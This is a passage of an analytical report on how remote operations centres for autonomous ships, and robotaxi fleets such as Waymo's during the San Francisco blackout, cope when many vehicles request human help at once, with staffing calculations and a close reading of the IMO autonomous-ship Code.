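The best-documented surge in requests for help from an autonomous fleet happened on land. Waymo, a robotaxi company, designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars reached dead lights on the same afternoon.

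Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these confirmation requests and a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power, so the same cause affected both the cars and some of the places they would normally return to. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

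Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops involved dark signals, and how many the power cut caused is hard to tell without a figure for an ordinary Saturday. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but this must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. The summary also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's 96% figure.

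*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service. A stopped car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers made 31 calls totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. While on hold, they could not tell Waymo which car to move first. A remote operations centre for ships could have the same problem if the coastguard, the port and other ships all call during a surge, so someone other than the watchstanders should answer.

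Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car did more or less what its designers intended. The problem was a rule that was harmless for one car but unworkable for hundreds, so testing a single car would not have revealed it.

Nobody outside Waymo can check how large its remote staff should have been, because at the hearing the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a weak source, puts the remote assistance staff at about 70 but does not make clear how many work at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand report in Ukrainian, cites the robotics professor Missy Cummings as saying that a stoppage takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve.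 That figure is hard to verify, but if each call took 20 minutes, the last ships in the illustrative fleet would still wait 100 minutes.

### More stopped fleets in 2026

The closest case to a simultaneous software failure occurred in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 of them halted one evening. The police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries.

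Weather caused several smaller stops. In Atlanta in May, a flash flood caught a handful of Waymo cars, and the company suspended service there. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one passenger's car got stuck three times, and a remote agent had to reverse it out twice. The first estimate for roadside help was 54 minutes. Waymo uses official flood alerts as one of its warnings, but this flood came before the alert. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo paused service in that city in November after more trouble with flooded streets.

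On 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood still so long that their batteries ran out. Standing still was a safe state at first, but no longer was by the time help arrived.

### Why a ship is a different problem

A car can stop within seconds and stay where it is, but a ship needs power to hold its position and drifts without propulsion. If the current and wind push a ship at one knot, it moves 2.5 nautical miles during the longest wait in the example. At two knots, it moves five. The danger depends almost entirely on what lies downwind.

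However, a ship often has more time than a car. A car that stops at a junction blocks an ambulance immediately, while a ship that stops ten miles offshore may not get in anyone's way for hours. On a calm day in open water, perhaps fifteen of the eighteen ships could wait two and a half hours without harm. In a strait or a port approach, a ship has little more room than the cars in San Francisco, and it takes much longer to move out of the way.

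Outside help is also harder to get at sea. When driverless cars stalled, firefighters got into Waymo cars and moved them, and passengers in Wuhan climbed out. For a stalled ship, someone has to send a tug, and eighteen ships may need the same one.

### Recognising a surge

Each watchstander sees calls from only six ships, so it may take time for anyone to realise that the whole fleet is in trouble. Three paragraphs of the International Maritime Organization's Code bear directly on this.

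Under paragraph 13.4.2, a desk that shows alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and to delegate the alerts of selected ships to another desk. This works well when one ship needs help, because the watchstander who takes it over can hand the alerts of the other five to a colleague with two clicks. In a surge, all three desks are full, so nobody is free to take delegated alerts. Sorting by ship may also hide the pattern, since eighteen copies of the same fault appear under eighteen names. A display that can also sort by symptom would show the pattern immediately.

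Paragraph 13.4.4 classifies abnormal situations that concern more than one ship as alarms. Under the bridge-alert rules on which the chapter builds, an alarm requires immediate attention and action. This classification is useful because a small problem on one ship, such as a brief loss of a camera, may deserve no attention until a second ship has the same problem. But the centre has to define "concerning more than one" carefully. In the illustrative fleet, about one call in six is followed by an unrelated call within 30 minutes. If every such pair counts as an alarm, the watch will get more than one false alarm a day and soon ignore them.

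Four calls within 30 minutes would be a better trigger for declaring a surge. That happens by chance only about three times a year, whereas in a real surge the fourth call arrives almost at once. Two ships with an identical fault could trigger a separate alarm. Waymo has since added a similar alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights.

Paragraph 13.4.3 says that when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. This is sensible for one ship, because an operator who keeps turning to other ships may come back to find the first one aground, as happened in Arholm's experiment. But if eighteen ships have emergencies at once, the rule seems to require eighteen operators. It also prevents watchstanders from spending only ten minutes making each ship safe before moving on, which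 would cut the wait for the last ships from 150 minutes to 50, unless a ship in a stable fallback state no longer counts as an emergency. The text doesn't specify whether it does.

### Passing ships to another crew

The SEAMLESS plan that Krogness describes relies on a second remote crew. Suppose a second centre also has 18 ships and three watchstanders, and the two centres agree to help each other. If calls are unrelated, a caller would have to wait about two times in a million with six people serving 36 ships, nearly 400 times less often than with three people serving 18.

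If a shared fault affects only the first fleet, all six people can work on its ships, and the average wait falls from 75 minutes to 30. But nobody watches the second fleet for an hour and a half. If the fault affects both fleets, the six people have 36 calls to handle and the average wait is 75 minutes again, so the arrangement that looked 400 times better does not shorten the wait.

So the owner should choose a partner whose ships run different software, use a different satellite network and sail in different waters. This is less convenient, because a crew can most easily take over ships that resemble its own, and the crew needs approvals and training for unfamiliar ones.

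If only some of the ships are in trouble, the centre should hand over the healthy ones and keep those its watchstanders already understand. Each handover takes the five minutes assumed earlier for understanding a ship, plus the call itself, and the outgoing watchstander may have no time to explain the problem.

### Reserve staff

Extra staff are one of the few remedies that work equally well whatever caused the surge, because people do not share the ships' software. They help more the sooner they arrive. The table assumes six extra people and ignores the time needed to brief them.

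| Staff | Average wait | Wait for the last ships |
|---|---|---|
| Three on watch, no reserve | 75 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Six more at home, 40 minutes away | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Six more in the building, 5 minutes away | 18 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Nine on watch | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

Keeping six people in reserve in the building is nearly as good as having nine on watch, and the six can spend the day on voyage planning, training or paperwork. They would be there at three in the morning only if the owner paid for a night shift. They also need spare desks and enough network capacity to run nine full sets of screens at once.

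An event on shore can make reserve staff unavailable just when the ships need them. During the San Francisco power cut, city officials advised residents to stay at home. If the blackout that disrupts a centre also stops the trains, on-call staff may take much longer than 40 minutes to arrive.

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Blasting News reports Waymo's claim that it has improved its "surge-staffing", but gives no numbers. A shipowner could test such a claim with an unannounced drill that measures how many qualified people are at a desk after 5, 30 and 60 minutes.

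### Ranking by time to danger

If ships have to wait, the centre should help those closest to danger first. This order doesn't change the average wait when all calls take the same time, but it can keep a ship from running aground. If the watch answers eighteen simultaneous calls in random order, a ship 20 minutes from danger has a one in six chance of being among the first three.

Even with perfect ranking, three people who each spend half an hour per ship can reach every ship in time only if no more than three ships are within 30 minutes of danger, no more than six within an hour, no more than nine within an hour and a half, and so on. These limits are generous because they count a ship as reached when a watchstander starts helping it. If five ships are 20 minutes from danger, at least two will get help too late, whatever the order. A supervisor can run this check every hour to see whether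 the fleet could survive a surge in ships needing help at that moment.

The danger to one ship may depend on another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. In a channel, the ship at the front may have two hours before it is in danger but should still get help first if four others cannot move until it does.

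A shared fault can also corrupt the ranking. If the ships calculate their own time to danger from a spoofed satellite position, the list will be wrong for all of them, with no visible sign of the error. The centre should therefore make its own estimate of each ship's time to danger, using the ship's last trusted position, the chart and the wind forecast. A rough estimate is enough to distinguish between a ship half a mile from land and one in mid-ocean.

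SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for operational problems. Waymo has published no details, so we can't tell whether it would have shortened the ambulance's 40 minutes.

### One command to the whole fleet

Eighteen half-hour calls take nine hours of work. Sending a single instruction to all the ships takes a minute, and may be the only remedy fast enough for a shared fault. For example, if an engineer finds after half an hour that the ships need to restart one program, the centre can send that command to all of them at once.

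Waymo did something similar when it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Waymo gave the command almost an hour after the requests had surged, and most of the city's incident reports came after the command. It could stop more cars from joining the queue, but it did little for those already stuck at a junction.

The fault that disables a group of ships can also keep them from acting on a group command. A frozen navigation computer will not carry out the command, and a ship without a link will not receive it, so the separate fallback software should be able to carry out a few simple group commands by itself. A group command can also create a new problem on several ships at once. For example, "stop" may suit sixteen ships but put two others in the path of a tanker. The centre could try the command on one ship first, wait a minute and then send it to the others,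 leaving out any in a traffic lane.

Giving the ships information can be better than giving them orders. Waymo can now mark a part of the city as blacked out, so that cars there expect traffic lights to be out and ask fewer questions. If a similar notice cut the calls in the example from eighteen to six, the average wait would fall to 15 minutes. But the ships would then act without a human check in unusual conditions. This seems acceptable for a question that remote staff nearly always answer with yes, but unwise for one where they often say no.

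### Buying time before the surge

Ships can also be designed to hold a fallback state until help arrives. With three watchstanders, that state must last at least two and a half hours for help to begin on the last ship, and three hours for it to finish. If it lasts only one hour, the watchstanders reach nine ships in time and nine too late. Marine Technology News lists fail-safe mechanisms and the ability to bring any vessel into a safe state among the essentials for running several vessels at once, but does not specify how long that state should last.

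An owner can therefore trade people for endurance:

| Watchstanders | Time the fallback state must last for help to finish |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 hours |
| 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour |

For most owners, three hours of endurance will be cheaper than six extra desks, but the calculation has to use the conditions in which a surge is likely. Endurance helps only if the shared cause of the surge leaves the fallback itself intact. A gale that sends many ships into fallback also pushes them harder and drains their batteries faster, so an all-electric ferry that can hold position for four hours in a calm may manage only one.

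Limiting the number of ships in one area reduces the number of calls a local problem can cause. If no more than three of the eighteen ships may be in a strait at once, then jamming, fog or a confusing traffic scheme there can produce at most three calls, and the watch can answer all of them immediately. If six ships were there and all called, the last three would wait half an hour. The limit doesn't help with a worldwide satellite outage or a fault triggered by a date, because these affect ships wherever they are.

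Robotaxi companies can impose a limit after trouble starts. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). A car can leave a freeway at the next exit, but a ship halfway through a strait may need another two hours to get out, so its owner has to set the limit before it enters.

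## How regulators approve one centre for many ships

Under the International Maritime Organization's Code, a flag state approves ships one at a time, and approves the shore centre again for each ship. An owner with eighteen ships therefore needs many certificates, but the only required document that must cover the whole fleet is a staffing plan. The Code sets no supervision ratio. It also leaves open whether one master may command several ships, although governments had accepted the idea in principle three years before they adopted the Code.

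### Which ships the Code covers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the Code in May 2026. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, which mostly means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It does not cover warships, high-speed cargo craft or passenger ferries. Governments may apply it to smaller cargo ships "as far as practicable". Massterly's three ships sail between Norwegian ports, so Norway decides which rules they must meet.

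The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" instead of the "shall" of a binding code. It supplements the existing treaties rather than replacing them. A flag state uses the Code where it considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient for an autonomous ship. The examples below assume that the eighteen illustrative ships are large enough, sail internationally, and have flag states that follow the Code in full.

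### A certificate for every pairing of ship and centre

Each ship needs a safety certificate, and under paragraph 5.3.1 the centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Before issuing one, a surveyor tests the centre and checks that it is compatible with that ship. Separate checks make sense when ships differ, because a desk that can steer one ship may not work with another's thrusters. A centre that operates eighteen sister ships needs eighteen nearly identical certificates, none of which shows that it can look after all eighteen at once.

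A manning document sets out how many people a ship needs to operate safely and what qualifications they need. Under paragraphs 5.9.2 to 5.9.4, each ship gets a manning document, and the centre gets a separate one for each ship. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan.

| Document | One centre | With a backup centre |
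|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for the ships | 18 | 18 |
| Centre certificates | 18 | 36 |
| Manning documents for the ships | 18 | 18 |
| Manning documents for the centres | 18 | 36 |
| Master plans | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 110 |

The master plan matters most for the size of the watch. If each of the centre's eighteen manning documents lists one navigator on watch, together they require eighteen navigators, and the plan has to show how three people can fill those posts. The Code gives no method for this. But under paragraph 5.9.6, flag states should consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation when they decide on safe manning. A plan that works only while seventeen of the ships are operating normally arguably falls short of that, and a flag state could reasonably ask for a surge calculation before approving it.

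A flag state could also limit the number of ships directly. The record attached to each centre certificate has a space for limitations, and its examples include the human element and the number of control stations. An official could write "no more than six ships per watchstander" there, but the form has no prompt for this. The Code's framework for the concept of operations suggests a numerical limit on traffic around a ship, such as "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", but has no similar example for the number of ships per person.

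If the flag state agrees, a company that operates centres can set up a separate safety management system for them, with one management certificate per centre. An auditor of that system would look at the centre as a whole, so the centre's certificate may be a better place to require surge drills than eighteen separate certificates.

### Adding the second ship

Paragraph 6.4.2 comes closest to covering the extra work that more ships create. If a flag state has approved watchstanders to control one ship, "it may be necessary to review the approval assumptions" when the centre adds a second. The flag state decides how much of the risk assessment to repeat.

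Before the Code took effect, Massterly's engineering project increased the number of ships one at a time, so the people involved gained some experience before each step. Under the Code, a lenient flag state could approve the second ship after a short review, then use the same reasoning to approve the eighteenth, even though the desk would already be much busier.

It is also unclear who should carry out the review if the new ship has a different flag. The new ship's flag state has to approve that ship anyway, but the first ship's flag state has more reason to worry because its ship is losing some of the watchstander's attention. It should at least learn of the change through the master plan if the owner must have the plan reapproved whenever a ship joins, but paragraph 5.9.4 does not cover revisions.

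### Whether one master may command several ships

Paragraph 14.2.1.14 allows only one master per ship at any given time, but it does not limit how many ships each master may have. Chapter 18, on remote operations, and the framework for the concept of operations do not address this either.

Governments discussed the question in a joint working group of IMO's safety, legal and port formalities committees. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) records an agreement that a master may be responsible for several ships at the same time "under certain conditions". The group left the conditions for the committees to work out.

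They never did so in detail. At the group's next meeting, described in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), members agreed that a master can delegate certain tasks but not overriding responsibility for the ship. They then declared their work plan complete without returning to the conditions.

In March 2025, Germany circulated a draft submission with the United Kingdom, Spain, the Netherlands, and organisations representing shipmasters, transport workers and other maritime professionals. The draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), noted that the Code had no provision on the subject. It proposed finishing the voluntary Code first and studying the question afterwards, during a period of gathering experience. Shipmasters and transport workers have an obvious interest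 in keeping one master per ship, but there was also a practical reason to wait, since hardly anyone had tried putting one master in charge of several ships.

The draft also contained a clause to protect watchstanders from too many systems and interfaces, but the adopted chapter on manning does not. Annex 1 of the Code calls for a summary of tasks that can be used to evaluate each operator's expected workload, although it covers one ship at a time.

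An owner who wants one master for six ships therefore has to persuade the flag state. The owner can point out that the Code does not forbid this and that governments accepted the principle in 2023. A cautious flag state can reply that the 2023 agreement depended on conditions that do not yet exist.

### What one master would have to do

In the illustrative centre, each watchstander could be master of six ships, or the supervisor proposed in CMOROC's staffing model could be master of all eighteen.

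If each watchstander is a master, one who takes over a single ship is still master of the other five while two colleagues watch them. Command of those five ships could pass to the colleagues during the emergency, but they would need time to understand each ship first. Alternatively, the colleagues could act on behalf of the first watchstander, who would be too busy to supervise them. This option is faster and seems compatible with the 2024 agreement on delegating tasks, but it leaves the first watchstander responsible for five ships that they are not watching.

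Making the supervisor master of all eighteen avoids these transfers but creates a bottleneck. Under paragraph 13.3, the master should receive alerts at all times. At two alerts per ship per hour, as in the earlier example, the master of eighteen ships gets one every 100 seconds before any filtering. The master must also check and approve every change to a voyage plan. If jamming forces twelve ships to change their plans and each check takes five minutes, the last ship waits almost an hour for approval, however many watchstanders are free. Shift changes would also take an hour and a half instead of half an hour.

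Paragraph 14.2.1.12 could also cause trouble after a fleet-wide failure, because under it the master should be physically aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". If technicians have to board eighteen ships to repair a shared fault, a literal reading requires eighteen masters to go with them. A master who boards one ship also needs someone else to take over any other ships under their command.

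The drafters may not have intended this. Chapter 21 of the Code provides for people rescued from the sea to communicate with the centre from an uncrewed ship, which can hardly have a master aboard. Flag states will probably need an exception for rescues and a clear rule for short repair visits. An owner should ask for the rule on repair visits before a failure, since a shortage of masters could keep repaired ships idle.

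### Whether the risk assessment has to cover the fleet

Under paragraph 7.8, an assessment should consider random, systematic and systemic hazards. A systematic failure results from inadequate work processes, for example when nobody wrote a necessary test. A systemic failure results from the structure of the system, including unforeseen dependencies between its parts. Paragraph 7.9 adds events that may affect "more than one system at the same time".

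These words describe a common-cause failure well, but they probably refer to systems on one ship and in its centre. Both paragraphs concern the operational envelope, which the Code defines as the capabilities and limits of a particular ship. Paragraph 7.2 allows a ship to be assessed as a whole or function by function, and does not mention a fleet. The Code refers to several ships explicitly where a rule covers them, as in the rules on manning and alerts.

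An owner who submits a separate assessment for each of the eighteen ships would probably be following the Code, but there is a reasonable case for reading it to require a fleet-wide assessment. The assessment has to include the centre, and a watchstander who is busy with another ship is a weakness in the centre. The Code defines a system as a combination of interacting elements with a purpose, which could also cover eighteen ships under one watch. A flag state that wants a fleet-wide assessment can ask for one, because paragraph 6.1.4 lets it request further information.

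Paragraph 9.6.1 has the same limit. It calls for backup systems that keep a ship working after systematic failures as well as broken components. An identical second computer cannot meet that standard because it would have the same design faults, so a strict flag state might insist on different software in the backup. But if all eighteen ships carry the same main and backup programs, a fault in the main program can still send the whole fleet to its backups on the same day.

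Even the Code's safety target applies to single ships, each of which should be as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. As in the earlier beta-factor calculation, eighteen ships can each look acceptable even when a single fault can stop them all.

### When the ships fly different flags

Suppose eight of the eighteen ships fly one flag, six a second and four a third. Each flag state studies a shared software fault only for its own ships and assumes all three watchstanders are available. Each call takes 30 minutes.

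| Ships in the assessment | Last ships wait | Help finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| One ship alone | None | 30 minutes |
| Four ships, third flag | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Six ships, second flag | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Eight ships, first flag | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| All eighteen ships | 150 minutes | 180 minutes |

If the ships can hold their fallback state for two hours, all three flag states can conclude that the arrangement is safe. But in a fleet-wide failure, the watch can deal with only twelve ships in that time. The arithmetic in each assessment is correct, but each flag state has counted the same watchstanders as if they were available only to its own ships.

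Flag states could spot the mistake in the master plan, because each of them has to approve it and can see how many ships share the watch. Any flag state can also withhold approval, so the strictest may in effect set the standard for the whole centre. The Code has no procedure for resolving disagreements between flag states. An owner might respond by moving the strict state's ships to another centre or registering them elsewhere. The Code also refers to the manning documents "covered by" a plan, and an owner could take this to mean that one centre may have a separate plan for each flag, which would bring the double counting back.

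A problem found after approval may not prompt other flag states to review their certificates either. Under paragraph 5.6.2, if a centre certificate is withdrawn, the flag state is to review that ship's own certificate and the other certificates it has issued for the same centre. In the example, the first flag state would look again at its seven other ships. The paragraph does not extend the review to the ten ships under other flags, even if the certificate was withdrawn because of a fault in the centre's alarm display that affects all the ships.

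The centre may also be in a country that registers none of the ships. At IMO's joint working group in 2024, some delegations worried about how a flag state could oversee a centre in another country. One pointed out that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. According to IMO, its Legal Committee thought the two countries would need suitable arrangements for effective oversight. Without them, a flag state might be unable to make an unannounced visit at night, when it would learn most about the watch.

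A classification society could close much of this gap. Flag states may authorise a society to issue certificates on their behalf, and if all three choose the same one, its surveyors will see all eighteen ships and the whole watch. The flag states still have to instruct the society to assess the fleet as a whole and to share its findings with all of them.

### One shared fault in a systems analysis

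Under the Code, the owner and the flag state choose the assessment method. A footnote to paragraph 7.4 refers to several methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA is used to find unsafe control, which can cause an accident even if no component breaks, so it is well suited to cases like the San Francisco power cut.

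An STPA has four steps. The analysts first decide which accidents they want to prevent and which hazardous conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and information coming back. Next, they examine each command for ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when they should not, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen and write requirements to prevent it.

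In the invented chart fault from earlier, a damaged record in a new edition crashes the chart reader. A ship without a working chart leaves its operational envelope, holds position and calls for help.

An analyst who diagrams one ship, its software and its watchstander will find that the watchstander might take over too late, perhaps because of a missed alarm, an outdated picture of the situation or a slow link. The remedies are a clearer alarm and a better display. A careful analyst will add that the watchstander may be busy with another ship. The usual remedy is to pass the call to a colleague, which works if the two calls are unrelated.

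The same method gives different answers when the diagram contains the whole fleet:

| Step | One ship | Eighteen ships |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The ship drifts towards land without a chart | More ships lose their charts than the watch can help in time |
| Control | A watchstander controls the ship | A fleet manager sends out charts, and a supervisor assigns three watchstanders |
| Unsafe command | The takeover comes too late | The new edition goes to every ship at once |
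| Reason | Nobody notices the alarm | Nobody has loaded the edition on a ship first |
| Requirement | Chart failures must raise a clear alarm | No more than three ships, one per desk, load the edition first |

With the last requirement in place, the fault causes at most three calls, and each desk can answer its own immediately. The single-ship analysis cannot produce that requirement because its diagram has no fleet manager and no other ships. It also leaves out the supervisor's problem of assigning three people to eighteen calls.

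STPA can therefore handle a fleet-wide fault only if the analysts include the fleet in the diagram. It gives no probabilities and cannot show whether the centre needs three watchstanders or nine, so the analysts still need a queue calculation. The analysts may also overlook a dependency that the designers missed, particularly if the designers draw the diagram.

### Counting the layers of protection

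The same footnote refers to RBAT, the DNV risk tool described earlier, which assessors apply to each function that software or people on shore perform. RBAT compares failures with the measures against them, so it suits paragraph 7.9, which calls for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk.

An assessor might list three layers of protection against the chart fault: a second chart reader, the fallback state and a takeover by the watchstander. These look adequate for one ship, but the second reader loads the same damaged record and crashes too. When all eighteen ships fail together, the watchstanders can start on three, and the other fifteen have only their fallback state for at least half an hour.

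| Layer | One ship has an unrelated fault | All eighteen load the damaged chart |
|---|---|---|
| Second chart reader | Works | Fails on every ship |
| Fallback state | Works | Works if it does not need the chart |
| Takeover from shore | Available | Available to three ships at first |

Eighteen assessments would each count the watchstander as a layer of protection. Assessors could correct for this by asking how many ships might need each layer at the same moment, and giving the layer full credit only if it can serve them all. This adds a column to the worksheet but requires no new method.

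Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for remote operations centres, to support their certification. With such a database, owners could avoid having to identify every hazard from scratch, and centres could learn from hazards discovered at other centres. For a fleet, each entry should also state whether ships share the cause and whether they share the trigger. But assessors who rely on one list will all miss what it leaves out, so an owner should still do some of the analysis without it.

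### National and class rules

Under MGN 703, the UK's guidance for uncrewed workboats, a vessel should enter a safe state when the centre is short of staff. This is more definite than the Code because a flag state can check it. But MGN 703, like the Code, sets no supervision ratio, so an owner could meet the minimum staffing with three people present and still have eighteen vessels needing their attention.

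Classification societies concentrate on equipment. Their UR E22 rules, for example, contain far more detail than MGN 703 about how a supplier should test and record a software change. The societies have set up a joint group to write industry guidelines for autonomous ships. According to IACS (2026), it is concentrating on navigation, connectivity and cybersecurity, which all matter for shared failures. The list does not include the size of the watch, so flag states will probably continue to decide that.

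An owner could therefore get a classification society to approve the software and a flag state to approve the staffing without either checking whether a software fault would overwhelm the staff. The simplest remedy is to give both the same scenario, in which a stated number of ships fail at once. The society would check how long the fallback lasts, and the flag state would check how soon help arrives.

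### The timetable to a binding code

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the planned dates:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee works on a framework for gathering experience |
| 2028 | Governments develop the binding code and consider a new SOLAS chapter |
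| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the binding code |
| 1 January 2032 | The binding code enters into force |

According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), some delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as the target for adoption and accepted that this target might have to change. Binding standards for watchstanders' qualifications will also take time, because the committee plans to issue guidance first.

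The committee had meant to start on the framework in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time. The draft instructions for December include designing a reporting form and choosing the data it will collect. That choice could determine what governments learn about centres with several ships. If each form covers one ship, as most of the Code's certificates do, governments may receive eighteen unrelated reports about a single fault that stopped eighteen ships. A form for each centre could record how many ships each person was watching, how many requested attention at once and how long the last one waited. It could also record who was master of each ship, giving governments the evidence they lacked when they postponed that question.

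Even good forms may not produce enough evidence in time. In the earlier case with a β of 1%, the whole illustrative fleet fails together about once in 11 years, which gives it a 26% chance of such a failure between the start of 2027 and the middle of 2030. Ten independent fleets of that size would have a 95% chance of at least one such failure between them, but no public account describes even one fleet that large. Governments will probably have to write the binding rules before they see a fleet-wide failure at sea, so they should collect results from surge drills and simulator tests as well as accident reports.
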